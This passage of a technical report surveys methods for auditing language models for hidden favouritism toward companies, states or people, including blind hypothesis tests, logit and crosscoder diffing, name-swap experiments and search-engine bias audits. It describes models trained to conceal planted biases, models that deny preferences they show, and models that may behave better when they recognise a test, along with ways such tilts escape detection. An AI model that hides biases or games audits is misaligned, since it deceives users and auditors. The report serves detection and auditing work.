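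The grouping step could hide favouritism. Suppose model A recommends the accounting program Alder to small businesses while model B recommends Birch, and the describing model produces 50 statements about this difference. In 26 of them, A recommends a particular program, and in the other 24, B does. The software may put all 50 in one group about recommending a particular program. It would then discard the group because A accounts for only 52% of the statements, below the 65% threshold. Grouping the statements by beneficiary would show that A favoured Alder 26 times and B never did.

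The describing model can also be biased. Using Gemini to compare two versions of Gemini is harmless when they differ only in whether they use a table. But if both versions favoured Google, a describing model with the same preference might leave out a recommendation of Google's services as unremarkable. An auditor should therefore use describing models and judges from more than one developer.

### Testing each description blind

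In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on avoiding false findings. They first group the prompts by subject. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from each of the two models being compared and proposes one hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then reads the hypothesis and one answer to a new prompt from the same group, without being told which model wrote it. It scores, from 0 to 100, how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.

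If the hypothesis is useful, the two models' answers should get different scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, which is the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. They calculate a *p*-value for each hypothesis and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5%.

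A test of the whole method compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to adopt a persona. The test covered 36 personas, with four runs of the search for each, and counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups of prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one group produced a hypothesis that correctly described the adopted persona, and on average 65% of the groups did.

This result is impressive, but less so for an auditor. Pope and colleagues chose the 36 personas from a larger set because those ones show up reliably in free text, so the test excluded changes that are hard to see. Also, nearly 99% of the groups produced a hypothesis that passed the blind test, so about a third of the groups had one that passed without identifying the persona. These hypotheses usually described related but less specific traits.

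Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis can pass the test even if part of it is false. Their hypotheses often combine several differences, since more clues make it easier to tell the models apart. A hypothesis that a model "writes shorter answers and favours Alder" could pass on length alone. To test for favouritism, an auditor should test the claim about Alder separately.

### From a persona to one favoured entity

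A persona can affect almost every answer, whereas a preference for one bank matters only when banks come up. Suppose the preference shows in a fraction *q* of one model's answers. If the judge scores those answers perfectly and all the others at random, the AUC is

0.5 + *q*/2.

Pope and colleagues used at most 400 judgments per hypothesis. With that many, the AUC has to reach about 0.6 to pass the strictest threshold they discuss, so the preference would have to show in about 20% of answers. If it showed in only 3.4%, as often as the harmful advice appeared in the Qwen test, the AUC would be 0.517. By their approximate formula, detecting that with 80% power would take about 7,100 judgments, even for a single hypothesis tested at the 5% level.

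The describing model also has to see an example of the preference before anyone can test for it. If the preference shows in 3.4% of answers, a sample of 20 has a 50% chance of containing at least one example. If it shows in one answer in a thousand, the chance is 2%. Using more groups of prompts gives more chances to find an example, but the describing model can easily overlook a single one among 20 answers.

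Pope and colleagues' other experiments offer some direct evidence about entities. In one, they altered ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B and searched for side effects. The altered model repeatedly brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures from those places. One of the altered facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The search therefore turned up particular states by name without any question about states. However, the side effect was easy to notice because it appeared in answers to unrelated prompts, and mentioning a country is not the same as favouring it.

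In another experiment, they examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses passed with prompts about personality, but an average of 10 out of 50 passed when the prompts were the openings of Wikipedia sentences. The hypotheses that passed described answers that were vague, incomplete or wrong, and Harry Potter was not among their recurring themes. An auditor would have learned that the training had damaged the model's answers about people and things, but not which subject it had targeted.

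These results suggest that the method could find a beneficiary that appears throughout a model's answers. It would probably miss one that benefits only in its own market, unless the auditor concentrates the prompts on that market.

### Comparing token scores

An auditor who can read the models' token scores may find a preference that rarely reaches the answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from while both process the same ordinary web text. Before turning its predictions into probabilities, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For token *v* after text *x*, the difference is

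Δ(*v*, *x*) = fine-tuned model's score − original model's score.

At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated texts.

Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it does not belong. Further training had taught the model to hide these biases. The tokens that rose most often included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The list contained words related to at least a third of the biases, although nobody had written prompts to look for them. The results also depended on the choice of text, as Spanish and multilingual texts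 produced words for colours, which matched a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish.

A favoured company's name could emerge in the same way, even if it never became the most probable word. But Kocher and colleagues already had a list of biases to match words to. An auditor without one who saw "chocolate" rise would not know whether the model favoured it, avoided it or had been trained on more text about it. A company's name may also consist of several tokens or have another meaning, as "Apple" does. The method needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which outside auditors seldom get, and both models must divide text into the same tokens, which usually rules out comparisons with a rival model.

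### Comparing internal features

An auditor with white-box access to both models can compare their internal activity, even if different companies built them. As a model reads each token, it represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers try to break these lists into features, which are recurring patterns that stand for something recognisable, such as legal language or hiking trails. A crosscoder is a small neural network that learns one common set of features for two models.

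In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this method to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They ran both models on the same web pages and conversations and collected 100 million matched pairs of activations. The crosscoder had 131,072 features but had to reconstruct each pair using only about 200 of them, which encourages each feature to represent one distinct thing.

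An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss what is unique to one model, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations is more useful in training. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and let the models share the remaining 90%. If *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the patterns that represent it in Llama and Qwen, the crosscoder learns to make

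Llama's activations ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, over the shared and Llama-only features,

Qwen's activations ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*b*ᵢ, over the shared and Qwen-only features.

A Qwen-only feature cannot contribute to Llama's activations at all, so training has no reason to turn it into a shared one.

The features reserved for Qwen included one that Jiralerspong and Bricken call alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and others concerning Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. The crosscoder found these features without any instruction to look for politics or for a particular state, but the researchers already suspected from earlier work that such differences existed. They report only one important feature they had not anticipated. It came from a comparison of two other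 models and controlled how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests for copyrighted text.

### What steering confirmed

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested what a feature does by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Party feature made it produce something like propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. Strengthening the American feature turned a balanced answer from Llama into an assertion of American superiority.

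They repeated this on 30 prompts for each feature and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Each effect was also specific to one country. Even when the prompts asked about other countries, the steered models brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness, which a general tendency toward propaganda or national pride would not explain.

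The evidence of bias in normal use is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Without steering, Qwen refused the question about Tiananmen, and weakening the feature removed the refusal, so the feature probably contributes to Qwen's ordinary behaviour. Llama's unsteered answer was balanced, and weakening the American feature had no interpretable effect. Steering showed that this feature can produce claims favouring the United States, but it did not show that Llama normally favours the country.

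Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built that model on a version of Qwen3, so the finding is not independent confirmation.

### False positives and the need to recognise a beneficiary

In an artificial test with known answers, reserving features recovered more of the concepts unique to one model but usually also labelled more shared concepts as unique. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety work, because auditors can check a false lead but would never see a missed feature.

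Each model had 6,553 reserved features. After inactive features and those without a clear meaning were removed, 5,129 leads remained for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. Most did not correspond to any important difference in behaviour. Features that scored as highly exclusive to one model included hiking trails, the phrase "building materials" and a framework for building websites. Both models also had supposedly exclusive features for hacking and sexual content, although they refuse such requests in similar ways.

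A feature can look exclusive to one model because the two models represent the same idea differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the pattern for a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current methods can misclassify the rotated version as a new feature. It recommends treating any such feature as a hypothesis. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model doesn't avoid this problem, since Jiralerspong and Bricken had similar trouble in preliminary experiments with fine-tuned models.

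To shorten the list, they had Claude describe each feature from the ten passages that activated it most, and state whether it related to harmful content. This left 251 features for Qwen and 351 for Llama, mostly about violence, sex and hacking. The descriptions did not identify who benefited. Claude described the Party feature as terms related to human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, which could equally fit a model that criticises the government. People had to suspect the feature mattered and then steer the model with it to see which side the model favoured.

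An auditor could easily miss favouritism toward a company at this stage. A feature for Alder might get the description "references to accounting software", which nobody would consider harmful. The crosscoder might also fail to find the feature. In five training runs with reserved features, it found the Party feature every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times, but the narrower features for Taiwan and Hong Kong only twice each. A single company is probably an even narrower subject, so an auditor would need several runs and perhaps a larger share of reserved features.

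### A search designed to find beneficiaries

An auditor can adapt these methods by choosing prompts in which one entity's gain is another's loss. The prompts could ask the model to choose one supplier, rank banks, decide which of two firms was to blame for a failed project, or write a program that needs an outside service. Some prompts should leave out names, so that the model can introduce a beneficiary the auditor never considered. Others should include several comparable names chosen at random, to reveal differences in tone or in how the model excuses mistakes.

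Such prompts can make a tilt show up much more often. Suppose one WildChat prompt in a thousand concerns accounting software. A sample of 1,000 would then include about one prompt that could reveal favouritism toward Alder. If the auditor instead spreads 1,000 prompts evenly over 50 markets, 20 of them concern accounting software. If the new release recommends Alder in 60% of those and the old one in 20%, the auditor can expect about eight more recommendations of Alder from the new release. That difference is enough reason to try a second, larger set of prompts about accounting software.

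The describing model should then answer a fixed set of questions about each difference it reports:

- Which entity, if any, gains from this difference, and who owns it?
- Which entity loses?
- Does the gain come from a mention, a higher position, kinder wording, an omission or something else?
- Which of the two models produced it?

The describing model must be allowed to answer that nobody benefits, or it will invent beneficiaries. The software should group the answers by beneficiary and owner before it groups them by meaning, so that names are not lost in a general summary. It should also count categories, such as heat pumps or American banks. For each beneficiary, the auditor can count the prompts in which the audited model treated it better than the comparison model did, then subtract the prompts in which the audited model treated it worse. The auditor then runs a blind test of the largest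 net gains on new prompts, with one claim per hypothesis and a correction for multiple comparisons across every beneficiary counted.

A crosscoder can be more useful if the auditor asks which names a feature favours instead of whether it is harmful. The auditor can strengthen each feature while the model answers the competitive prompts, and record which names gain. Doing this for all 9,262 active and interpretable features in the Llama and Qwen comparison, with 50 prompts each, would take about 463,000 answers. That is a lot, but Jiralerspong and Bricken made roughly 500,000 queries to Claude in each experiment just to describe and check the features.

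None of these studies tried such a design, so nobody knows how well it would work. The prompts are a particular concern, because in the Gemma experiment even those that a model had rated as suitable failed to bring out the hidden assumption. Before relying on the search, an auditor could test it on a model whose system prompt mildly favours a randomly chosen company, then weaken the instruction until the search stops finding the name.

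## Experiments that swap one name for another

An automatic search may find that a new model recommends Alder more often than the old one did. The search cannot show that Alder's name is the reason, because the answers may also differ in the products they describe or the needs they assume the user has. A name swap tests whether the name is the reason by changing only the name between runs.

### The origin of the method in job applications

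Social scientists developed name-swapping experiments to study discrimination by employers. Two workers who look alike in survey data may have looked different to the employer, so a gap in pay or hiring does not prove discrimination. Some researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews instead, but the actors differed in many small ways and knew the purpose of the study, which could change how they behaved.

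Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by using only written applications. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, typically sending each employer two stronger and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

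Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one call back, while those with Black names had to send about 15. A white name brought as many extra calls as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the number of calls by nearly 30% for white names but by less for Black names, so the gap was wider among better-qualified applicants.

Bertrand and Mullainathan drew candidate names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as such. To check whether employers might be reacting to social class, they compared the education of the mothers who had chosen each name with how often employers called, and found little relation. An auditor who swaps company names has the same problem, because a model might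 react to the country, price or size a name suggests rather than to the particular firm.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method to estimate bias employer by employer. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the standard deviation of this gap across companies was 1.9 points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. They could identify 23 companies that discriminated while holding the false discovery rate to 5%.

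An audit for unknown beneficiaries has one decision-maker, the model, and the auditor searches among names instead of employers. The statistics are much the same. One result also shows why averages can mislead. Men and women got replies at similar rates overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, so some employers favoured men and others favoured women. A model could likewise treat American banks fairly on average while favouring one at the expense of the rest.

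### Why changing only the name isolates its effect

Let *Y*(*e*, *x*) be the outcome when entity *e*'s name appears on document *x*. If an auditor tries two names on each of *n* documents, the estimated effect of the name is

*T* = (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*(*e*, *x*ᵢ) − *Y*(*e′*, *x*ᵢ)].

Both terms in the bracket refer to the same document, so its price, features and wording cannot explain the difference. An employer who received one résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to assign names at random to make the two groups of résumés alike on average. If a model has no memory of earlier conversations, an auditor can show it the same document under both names in separate conversations.

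Using the same applications under both names also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model approves half of all loan applications 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If the auditor puts one bank's name on 1,000 applications and a second bank's name on 1,000 others, the difference in approval rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the same 1,000 applications appear under both names, the model still gives 2,000 answers, but the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

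Besides the model's choices, the auditor can score how harshly it judges a data breach, or how often it mentions a particular drawback of a product. Because the document lists the same drawbacks under both names, the auditor knows what a complete answer would contain and can count what the model leaves out under each name.

### Real brands against invented ones

Monaco and colleagues ran a name-swap experiment to complement their counts of brands in free answers. For each of 24 shopping questions, they gave a model five product pages from brands' official websites and asked it to rank them. They altered only one page, which had ranked near the middle in a trial run. They replaced every name on it, including those of the product, its technologies and its web address, with a placeholder, then filled the placeholders in different ways. They showed each page equally often in each position. GPT-5.5,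 Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 38,400 rankings with web search off.

| Names on the altered page | Positions lost, compared with the original names |
|---|---|
| Original brand, invented product | 0.14 |
| A more popular brand, invented product | 0.20 |
| A less popular brand, invented product | 0.25 |
| Invented brand, invented product | 0.44 |

The page had an average rank of 3.21 with its true names and 3.65 with invented ones, a difference of 0.44 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). The difference had the same direction for every model and in every sector. Rewriting the text to be clearer or more authoritative, without changing the facts, moved the page by only 0.02 positions.

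The page's position did not differ significantly between the two real substitutes, although one was at least four times as popular as the other. This is surprising because the same team found that popular brands appeared much more often in free answers. One explanation is that popularity makes a model more likely to name a brand but has little effect once the model is given the product page. Being known at all still helped, since the page ranked 0.19 positions higher with the less popular real brand than with the invented one.

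*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found a much larger effect in a more artificial setting. Three models were shown lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented ones. In all 670 valid trials, the model recommended the real brand.

The real brand's advantage nearly vanished when the invented brand had clearly better specifications. In those direct contests, the models chose the real brand less than 5% of the time. When Chu and Hou gave the invented brand only the smallest advantage they tested, it won 64% to 80% of contests, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimate that an extra 0.075 stars or a 7.3% lower price was enough to make the contest even. The models differed a lot, however. With the smallest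 rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of contests judged by GPT-4o-mini but only 22% of those judged by Claude Sonnet.

Across 14,395 further trials, price, rating and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in a product's rank, its position in the list explained 6.5%, and whether the brand was real explained 1.2%. The low figure for brand is not very reassuring, because quality explains more of the variation when researchers vary it more widely, and these products ranged from clearly good to clearly bad. Among products of medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.50 and the invented brands 5.62. Chu and Hou describe the brand as a tiebreaker, and many real choices between banks or accounting programs are between nearly equal options.

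The tiebreaker explanation also fits the smaller effect that Monaco and colleagues found. Their five pages described different products in full, so the models had plenty of information besides the name.

Neither result identifies a particular beneficiary. With one real brand among nine invented ones, a model that favours CeraVe gives the same answers as a model that favours any skincare brand it knows. Chu and Hou argue that the results reflect more than a general penalty for unknown names, partly because an invented rival with the smallest rating advantage won 43% of contests against Anker's cables and 67% against Duracell's batteries. To learn whether a model favours CeraVe over its actual competitors, though, an auditor has to put the competitors' names on the same product.

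### Where the names come from

Once an auditor has a name to test, swapping it for another can confirm a suspicion or verify a loyalty that researchers have planted. An auditor who has no candidates can take names from public lists.

A list of states to test can be nearly complete. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) used all 193 members of the United Nations to test how a brand's country of origin affects a model's suggestions. Comparing every pair of members would take 18,528 comparisons, which is feasible. The list still has a political boundary, since it leaves out Taiwan and Kosovo. For people, an auditor can use published lists of ministers, legislators, judges, central bank governors and company directors.

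Companies are harder because there are so many. Suppose a register contains 5 million companies and an auditor draws 10,000 at random. The sample has a 0.2% chance of including any particular beneficiary, so a random draw is a poor way to find a single small firm. It can still reveal a favoured category. If a certain state owns 1% of registered companies, the sample will contain about 100 of them, and the auditor can compare their average result with that of the others. To look for individual firms, it makes more sense to include every large company and every company the model names in free answers, then fill the rest of the list from the register. The list should include brands as well as their owners.

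The names also have to be comparable. If one prompt offers a bakery and Siemens as suppliers of train signals, the auditor can't learn anything about favouritism from the model's choice. The auditor can group names by industry and size, write short descriptions of the offers, and assign the descriptions to the names at random. Over many prompts, each name then gets good and bad offers about equally often.

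Invented names are useful as controls, provided they are unknown. Chu and Hou had a model propose 30 names for each type of product. They discarded names with more than 100 Google results and names about which any of the three models claimed specific knowledge, and kept 36 in all. Nobody could have chosen to favour such names, so if an auditor adds 1,000 of them to a list and the search flags ten, its false-alarm rate for unknown names is about 1%. But both brand experiments found that models rank unknown names lower, so the rate could easily be higher for familiar names. Real companies with similar public profiles are better controls for those. An invented name can also carry associations of its own, as with "ExfoTech Systems", an invented exfoliant brand that sounds more like a software company.

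### A tournament in two rounds

Testing each name separately would be expensive, but several names can share a prompt. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 names and asks the model to choose one of five suppliers in each prompt. For every name to appear 20 times, the auditor needs

10,000 × 20 / 5 = 40,000 prompts.

The 100 names with the most wins advance to a second round, where each appears 500 more times. If each prompt includes five of these names, the second round adds 100 × 500 / 5 = 10,000 prompts, for a total of 50,000.

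A name that the model treats like the others should win 20% of the time, or 4 of its 20 appearances. By chance, about 100 of 10,000 such names will win nine or more, so a favoured name needs about nine wins to reach the second round.

| True chance of winning a prompt | Chance of reaching the second round |
|---|---|
| 20% (no tilt) | 1% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% |

The second round is far more sensitive. With 500 appearances, a win rate of 26% is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 names, and a name with a true win rate of 30% would pass about 98% of the time. But the first round would eliminate most such names, so the auditor should probably spend any extra money on that round. Raising it to 100 appearances per name takes 200,000 prompts and gives a name with a 30% win rate about an even chance of advancing.

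The arithmetic assumes that each appearance is in a different prompt, with a different task and different rivals. It also assumes that most finalists are ordinary names that got there by chance. If the model favours all the banks from one country, and 30 of them reach the final, they will take wins from one another and each will look less unusual. The auditor can avoid this by giving every finalist four opponents drawn from the full list, but the second round then takes 50,000 prompts instead of 10,000.

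### Turning choices into scores

Counting wins treats all opponents as equal. A Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each name a positive strength, *s*. When the model chooses between two names, the probability that it chooses *i* over *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

If Alder has a strength of 3 and Birch of 1, the model should choose Alder 75% of the time. In longer lists too, the probability of choosing a name is its strength divided by the total strength of all the names in the prompt. If Alder were listed with four names of strength 1, the model would choose Alder 3/7 of the time, or about 43%.

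The auditor does not know the strengths and has to find the values that make the observed choices most probable. A simple method starts by setting every strength to 1, then repeatedly recalculates

new *s*ᵢ = (wins of *i*) / Σ (1 / total strength in the prompt),

where the sum covers every prompt in which *i* appeared. After each step, the auditor rescales the strengths so that they average 1, because doubling all of them would leave every probability unchanged. Suppose Alder wins 10 of 20 prompts against four opponents whose strengths stay at 1. Leaving out the rescaling, its estimated strength goes from 1 to 2.5, then to 3.25, and settles at 4. If Birch has the same record against opponents of strength 2, its strength settles at 8.

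After only 20 appearances each, about 115 of 10,000 ordinary names would win nothing by chance and get an estimated strength of zero, so the auditor should apply shrinkage to the estimates before ranking the names. The statistical model can also include a term for each position in the list. This matters because position explained more of the variation than brand did in Chu and Hou's trials.

The strengths are relative, so the tournament has to link the names. If banks compete only with banks and airlines only with airlines, the results can't determine how a bank's strength compares with an airline's. The rule also assumes that the odds between two names stay the same whichever others are in the prompt. This assumption can fail when two products are close substitutes. For example, a second program from Alder's maker might take most of its wins from Alder and few from Birch. And no set of strengths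 can represent a cycle in which a model prefers Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Alder.

### Forced choices among states and people

The best-known experiment of this kind on states and people is in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a life, and required them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. For the larger lists of outcomes, they repeatedly chose the pairs likely to be most informative instead of testing every pair. This gave more accurate results than random pairs for the same number of queries. A name tournament could use the same method in place of two fixed rounds.

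They scored the outcomes with a Thurstonian model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but treats the value of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved in each and fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same value as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Pakistani lives ranked above Chinese lives, Chinese lives above American lives, and the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

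These exchange rates are easy to misread because a model that responds only weakly to the number of lives will produce large ones from modest preferences. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is exp(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the gap between their *b* values. A gap of 2.3 gives a rate of about 10 if *a* is 1, but about 100 if *a* is 0.5. An auditor who wants to know how often a model would favour one state over another should look at the choice probabilities instead.

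### The dispute over whether forced choices reveal preferences

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that the forced choice produced the ranking of countries. They took 11 countries from the original analysis and, for every pair, asked GPT-4o to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from the other. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", the model chose it every time.

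*Utility Engineering* had already answered part of this objection. It acknowledges in its appendices that models sometimes pick "A" whatever the order of the options, and interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available. Asking each question in both orders turns such answers into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues predicted other choices better when they treated these answers as indifference, which supports the interpretation. The rankings also stayed similar across seven languages, different option labels and different wordings of the question.

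A model that was indifferent in this way would not produce a consistent ranking of countries, so the forced choices seem to measure something. But a preference is weak if it disappears when the model may decline to choose. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so the two analyses are not directly comparable. How much a weak preference matters in an audit depends on the task. A model that has to name one supplier or write code for one cloud service cannot answer "No preference", so a consistent tiebreaker could greatly benefit the winner. If users normally get a balanced comparison, the forced choice exaggerates the favouritism. An auditor can run the test with and without the option to decline and report the results separately.

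Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the consistency of forced choices in another way. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41% of these comparisons, meaning that its win rate never fell as the statement improved. Allowing the model to reason first raised this to 59%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74% with reasoning. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, an auditor can use the same method to check a flagged name, by improving or worsening the favoured company's offer in steps and seeing whether its win rate rises and falls with the offer. If it does, the steps also show how much worse the offer can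 get before the model stops choosing it.

The task a model is doing when it makes a choice can affect that choice more than the wording of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. They posed the same comparisons with no context and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, about what chance would produce.

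They also repeated part of the experiment on the value of outcomes. The ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread must be noise, because the largest of five estimates will always exceed the smallest. The tests on countries are better evidence that the task matters, because they include a comparison with rewording and temperature.

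### What newer audits of countries have found

Trhlik and colleagues were partly responding to an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million paired questions about places and concluded that it systematically favours the richer countries of the Global North. On the subjective traits, Trhlik and colleagues found that models from Mistral, Alibaba and Anthropic leaned toward the Global South. All five models moved further toward the South when writing a video script and toward the North when they had no context, so an audit that asks only questions without context measures one end of each model's range.

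Studies of brands have found different results. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) grouped recommended entities by headquarters location. GPT recommended American entities more than European ones in all eight topics and more than Asian ones in seven. Gemini behaved similarly, and DeepSeek favoured American entities less. The study counted recommendations, so American firms' popularity and merit may explain part of the difference. *Your LLM Has a Passport* (Betello and colleagues, 2026) examined how open-weight models rank shopping items. According to Monaco and colleagues' summary, models from the United States, Europe and China each favoured brands from their own region, and stating the user's location could change the rankings.

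A model can favour brands from its home region without ranking its home country first for beauty or culture. Auditors should therefore test states, their companies and their officials separately, rather than assume that one kind of national favouritism implies another.

The result can also change depending on whether the model sees countries together or one at a time. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to judge national positions labelled with the country's name. Instructions meant to reduce bias worked against the Soviet Union when the model saw one country's position alongside a neutral one, but mostly did not when it compared two countries' positions. In this design, each country's name appears with that country's own position, so a preference might reflect either. To isolate the effect of the name, an auditor would have to attribute the same position to different countries.

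### What else changes with a name

A swap shows that a name affected the answer, but the effect is not always favouritism. Chu and Hou note that a brand's name stands for everything the model has learned about the brand, including its other products, endorsements and customers' opinions. The auditor can supply such facts for both companies, such as that both answer support requests within a day. If Alder's advantage then disappears, the model was probably using its name as a clue about support. If the advantage persists as the auditor supplies more relevant facts, favouritism becomes more likely.

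In some tasks, a difference between names is harder to explain this way. A supplier's reputation is relevant to a purchase, but it should not affect how a model adds up the supplier's invoice or summarises its contract.

Swapping names can also make a document less believable. A page about running shoes looks odd under a hotel chain's name, and even another shoe company's name may not fit the technologies the page describes. Monaco and colleagues estimated the effect of such a mismatch by comparing the original brand with two other real brands, using the same invented product name. The mismatch lowered the ranking by an average of 0.08 positions, which was not statistically significant. But with every name removed, the models could still guess the original brand in 38% of cases, so the text contained other clues. These guesses did not explain the true brand's advantage. An auditor can reduce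 the problem by writing new documents that fit every name on the list equally well.

A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. A shopper is unlikely to paste a list of ten face creams with identical prices, ratings and ingredients into a chat. Realistic documents with small differences look less suspicious, although the auditor must randomise those differences. Showing one name per conversation hides the comparison completely, but takes more prompts than listing five names in each. A reasonable compromise is to run the tournament with lists and then test the finalists one at a time in ordinary tasks. If a name wins in the lists but has no advantage in those tasks, the lists may have created the preference, or the model may treat the two kinds of request differently. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether changing the task altered a model's preferences or only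 its guess about what the user wanted.

Most of these experiments also put the competing options directly in the prompt, whereas many AI products first search for documents and show the model only a few. Chu and Hou built a small system that works this way, with a separate program picking the products most similar to the user's request. The program gave the real brand an average rank of 8.5 out of 10, near the bottom. When it passed on only five products, the real brand never reached the model and so was never recommended, even though it had won every direct test.

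## What audits of search engines and recommender systems found

In Chu and Hou's last experiment, a separate search program selected the products shown to the model. Search engines and recommender systems (the programs that choose and order posts in a social media feed) make the same kind of selection. Researchers have audited both for well over a decade, mostly by observing the deployed system rather than changing one name at a time.

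### Comparing search engines with one another

In August 2010, Benjamin Edelman and Benjamin Lockwood ran 32 short queries, such as "email", "maps" and "calendar", on five search engines. They recorded who owned each organic result, meaning the unpaid listings that an engine's ranking program produces. The table shows how often each engine put a Google or Yahoo page first. It leaves out AOL, which used Google's results.

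| Search engine | Google page first | Yahoo page first | Any other page first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| Yahoo | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Bing | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Ask | 6 | 7 | 19 |

Each column compares search engines in the way a panel compares models. Google's services are equally popular whichever engine ranks them, but Google put them first 11 times and the other engines 3 to 6 times each. The odds of a Google page coming first were 11/21 on Google and 14/82 on the other three engines combined, a ratio of 3.1 (*p* = 0.02). Over the whole first page, the ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer significant.

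In principle, an auditor can use this design without suspecting any particular beneficiary, by giving every website its own column and looking for an engine that stands out from the others. Edelman and Lockwood, however, were looking for favouritism toward search companies' own sites. They chose queries about services that search engines offer and grouped the results by which search company owned them. If Bing had favoured a travel site that Microsoft did not own, the evidence would have been hidden in the last column, which contains most of the results.

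In *Investigating Search Bias* (2011), Wright objected that 32 hand-picked queries cannot show how common favouritism is. For *How Much Search Bias Is There?* (2011), he took 1,000 random queries from a log AOL released in 2006. In 6.7% of them, Google ranked its own content first and no other engine did. Bing did the same for Microsoft's content in 14.3%.

Wright also found that Google was about 16 times as likely as the other engines to show Google content on its first page. The percentages above look small because most random queries have nothing to do with any Google service. Irrelevant prompts also lower a language model's measured favouritism, so it makes sense to report it both across all prompts and across only those where the beneficiary is a plausible answer.

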